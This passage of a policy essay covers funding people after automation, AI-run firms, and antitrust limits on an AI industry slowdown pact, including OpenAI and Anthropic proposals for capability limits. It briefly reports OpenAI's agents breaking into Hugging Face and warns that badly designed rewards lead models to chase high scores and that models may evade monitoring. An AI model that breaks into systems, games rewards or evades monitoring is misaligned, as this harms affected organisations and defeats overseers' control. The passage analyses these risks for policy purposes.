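These measures are useful against a supplier that passes information between its customers, but they do not clearly apply to two factories whose separate AI systems each learn that cutting prices is unprofitable. To address that, a regulator would have to test the systems before firms used them or judge the resulting prices. Courts have long avoided judging prices because they would have to decide what a competitive price was.

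### Paying people who earn no wages

A government that wants to support people without jobs needs something to tax. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, and owners receive 40 and pay 20%. The government collects 26. If automation cuts workers' income to 10 and owners receive the other 90, the government collects 21 at the same rates. Raising the tax on owners to just under 26% or enough economic growth would close the gap. These amounts are manageable, so the difficulty is collecting money from owners and companies that can move or hide it.

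| Source of money | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and wage taxes | People having jobs | Shrinks with wages |
| Tax on consumption | People buying things | Misses companies that reinvest everything |
| Tax on profits or capital | Owners' returns | Owners can move capital or disguise income |
| Tax on computing | Chips, electricity or AI output | Also penalises uses of AI that replace nobody |
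| Public wealth fund | A public stake in companies | Takes a long time to build |

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages disappear. Shareholders who live on dividends would pay such a tax, and moving a factory abroad would not easily avoid it. But it would raise little from a production web, whose companies mainly buy machines from each other. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider taxing AI systems themselves in an economy where those systems absorb more and more of the resources. They compare this with harvesting a forest, since capital taken now cannot grow. A dollar growing at 10% a year becomes $6.73 after 20 years, so a government could collect more by waiting, but waiting makes sense only if people will still be able to collect the tax then.

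Kulveit and colleagues have proposed a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates. Mowshowitz supports the idea but asks how officials would distinguish this revenue from any other once most people act on an AI system's advice. A tax on computing avoids that problem because data centres are large and easy to find. But taxing only their electricity would raise too little to pay for a basic income. A charge of 10 cents on every kilowatt-hour that data centres are expected to use in 2030 would raise $100 billion worldwide, or about $12 per person. To pay for a basic income, the tax would have to be based on the value of what the computers produce.

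Arbel and colleagues would tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. They think such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, since a tax would not obviously make an AI system work less. But human owners might still invest less. One model they mention, the American Earned Income Tax Credit, would be of little use after full automation because it tops up low wages and gives nothing to people without jobs.

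With a public wealth fund, citizens would own part of the companies instead of relying on a yearly tax. Anthropic included such funds in a list of policy ideas in October 2025, along with taxes on computing. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Spending 3% of that each year provides almost $11,000 per resident. A fund that paid every American $20,000 a year from a 4% return would need about $170 trillion, close to the total net worth of American households in 2025. If automation made assets ten times more valuable, the fund would need to own only about a tenth of them.

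The fund could get shares without buying them if a law made every company issue new shares to it each year equal to 1% of the company's existing shares. After 20 years the fund would own 18% of every company, including the private ones that ordinary index funds miss. The government would not have to value the companies or make them sell anything. Existing owners would bear the cost, and some would try to register their companies elsewhere.

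Politicians can still cut a fund's payments, though residents can vote against those who do. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

### Why governments might loosen the rules

In Critch's scenario, governments relax their laws to attract automated companies, and American states already do something similar. A company can register in one state and do business in all of them, so states compete to offer laws that companies find convenient. Delaware earns about a quarter of its budget from registration fees, according to Davis. LoPucki concludes that this competition makes it almost impossible for any government to stop software from controlling companies.

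Governments have some power over companies that sell to the public, because they can regulate what a firm sells within their borders wherever it is registered, as California does with pricing software. Large markets could also admit only AI agents on an approved register, which would give other countries a reason to adopt compatible rules. The threat of exclusion would have much less effect on companies that sold only to other machines.

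Governments also fear falling behind other countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely change. This is a good argument for regulating the most advanced developers without waiting for a treaty. It applies less well to firms that use AI, because a foreign tile maker can automate whether or not its American competitors do.

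A more fundamental worry is that governments would stop needing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent people. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much and thinks people's influence comes from their ability to strike, rebel or refuse to work. He is no more hopeful, though, because automation would weaken all of these too.

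Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments also receive large incomes that do not depend on most people's work. Saudi Arabia pays for extensive public services and holds no national elections. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive such a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But both countries still need doctors, soldiers and police officers, whom a fully automated state could replace.

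Companies can also spend money to influence the rules. American companies may spend unlimited amounts on political advertising if they do not coordinate it with a candidate, and this right does not require them to have human managers. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI welcomed the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting in a set of policy ideas OpenAI published in April. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes industry-friendly policies and whose biggest donor has been OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. People still choose how to spend this money, but an AI-run firm with a profit target would presumably support whichever candidates promised the highest return.

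Arbel and colleagues reply that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate. Legislatures could ban AI from critical industries, let A-corps grow only after a record of good conduct, or require AI systems with different training so that they do not all share the same flaws. This is correct as a matter of law, but voters might find these powers too disruptive to use if their country depended on AI-run firms for food and electricity. They would need to set limits while they could still enforce them without disrupting those supplies.

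Some state legislatures have started working on AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law based on those that California, New York and Illinois had passed or were considering. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so a government's legal authority to regulate is a poor guide to when it will do so.

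Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to become much more capable, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Governments would then have time to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. Their argument reasonably answers the claim that change will be too fast for any legislature to keep up. It answers the worry about incentives less well, because a slow transition also gives companies more time to gain influence.

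### Agreements among competitors

Companies could also restrain themselves, but Critch's boards fail to agree to do so, partly because of antitrust law. AI developers faced the same obstacle in 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, senior employees of several companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes how each company would lose by slowing down alone.

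On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object to an agreement to slow down, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

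The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competing on price, which they had defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

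The consumer welfare standard makes this worse, because a safety agreement mostly benefits people outside the market. Suppose a slowdown costs subscribers $1 billion in delayed improvements but lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost everybody else $5 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. A court that looked only at the chatbot market would count the $1 billion loss but not the $5 billion that everybody else gains on average.

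Lawyers disagree about how such a case would end. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies should have described their plan as joint work on safety, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. Companies have little official guidance. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, American regulators withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

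Antitrust law has good reasons to restrict cooperation between competitors. A company that helps write a safety standard can shape it to delay a competitor. In Europe, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has called the AI companies' request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

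In late November OpenAI made a more specific proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors were being equally careful, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

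Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is appealing because it captures a model's general ability before its developer trains it for particular tasks.

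Anthropic's chief scientist responded to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, based on a score that combines many tests of ability.

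| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. He adds that limiting the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Loss would then become a proxy objective for regulators. He prefers to combine ability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

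These measures are harder to game but also harder to write into an agreement. Neither company's proposal settles who would punish a developer that broke the rules. The vending-machine cartels collapsed when one seller could gain by cheating, and a developer could gain far more by secretly training a stronger model.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei sees legislation as the only way to make compliance widespread. A company can still show some restraint on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Legislation would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit are not making an agreement with each other. A legal limit would be easier to apply to the few developers of the most advanced models than to the many thousands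 of firms that might let those models run their businesses.
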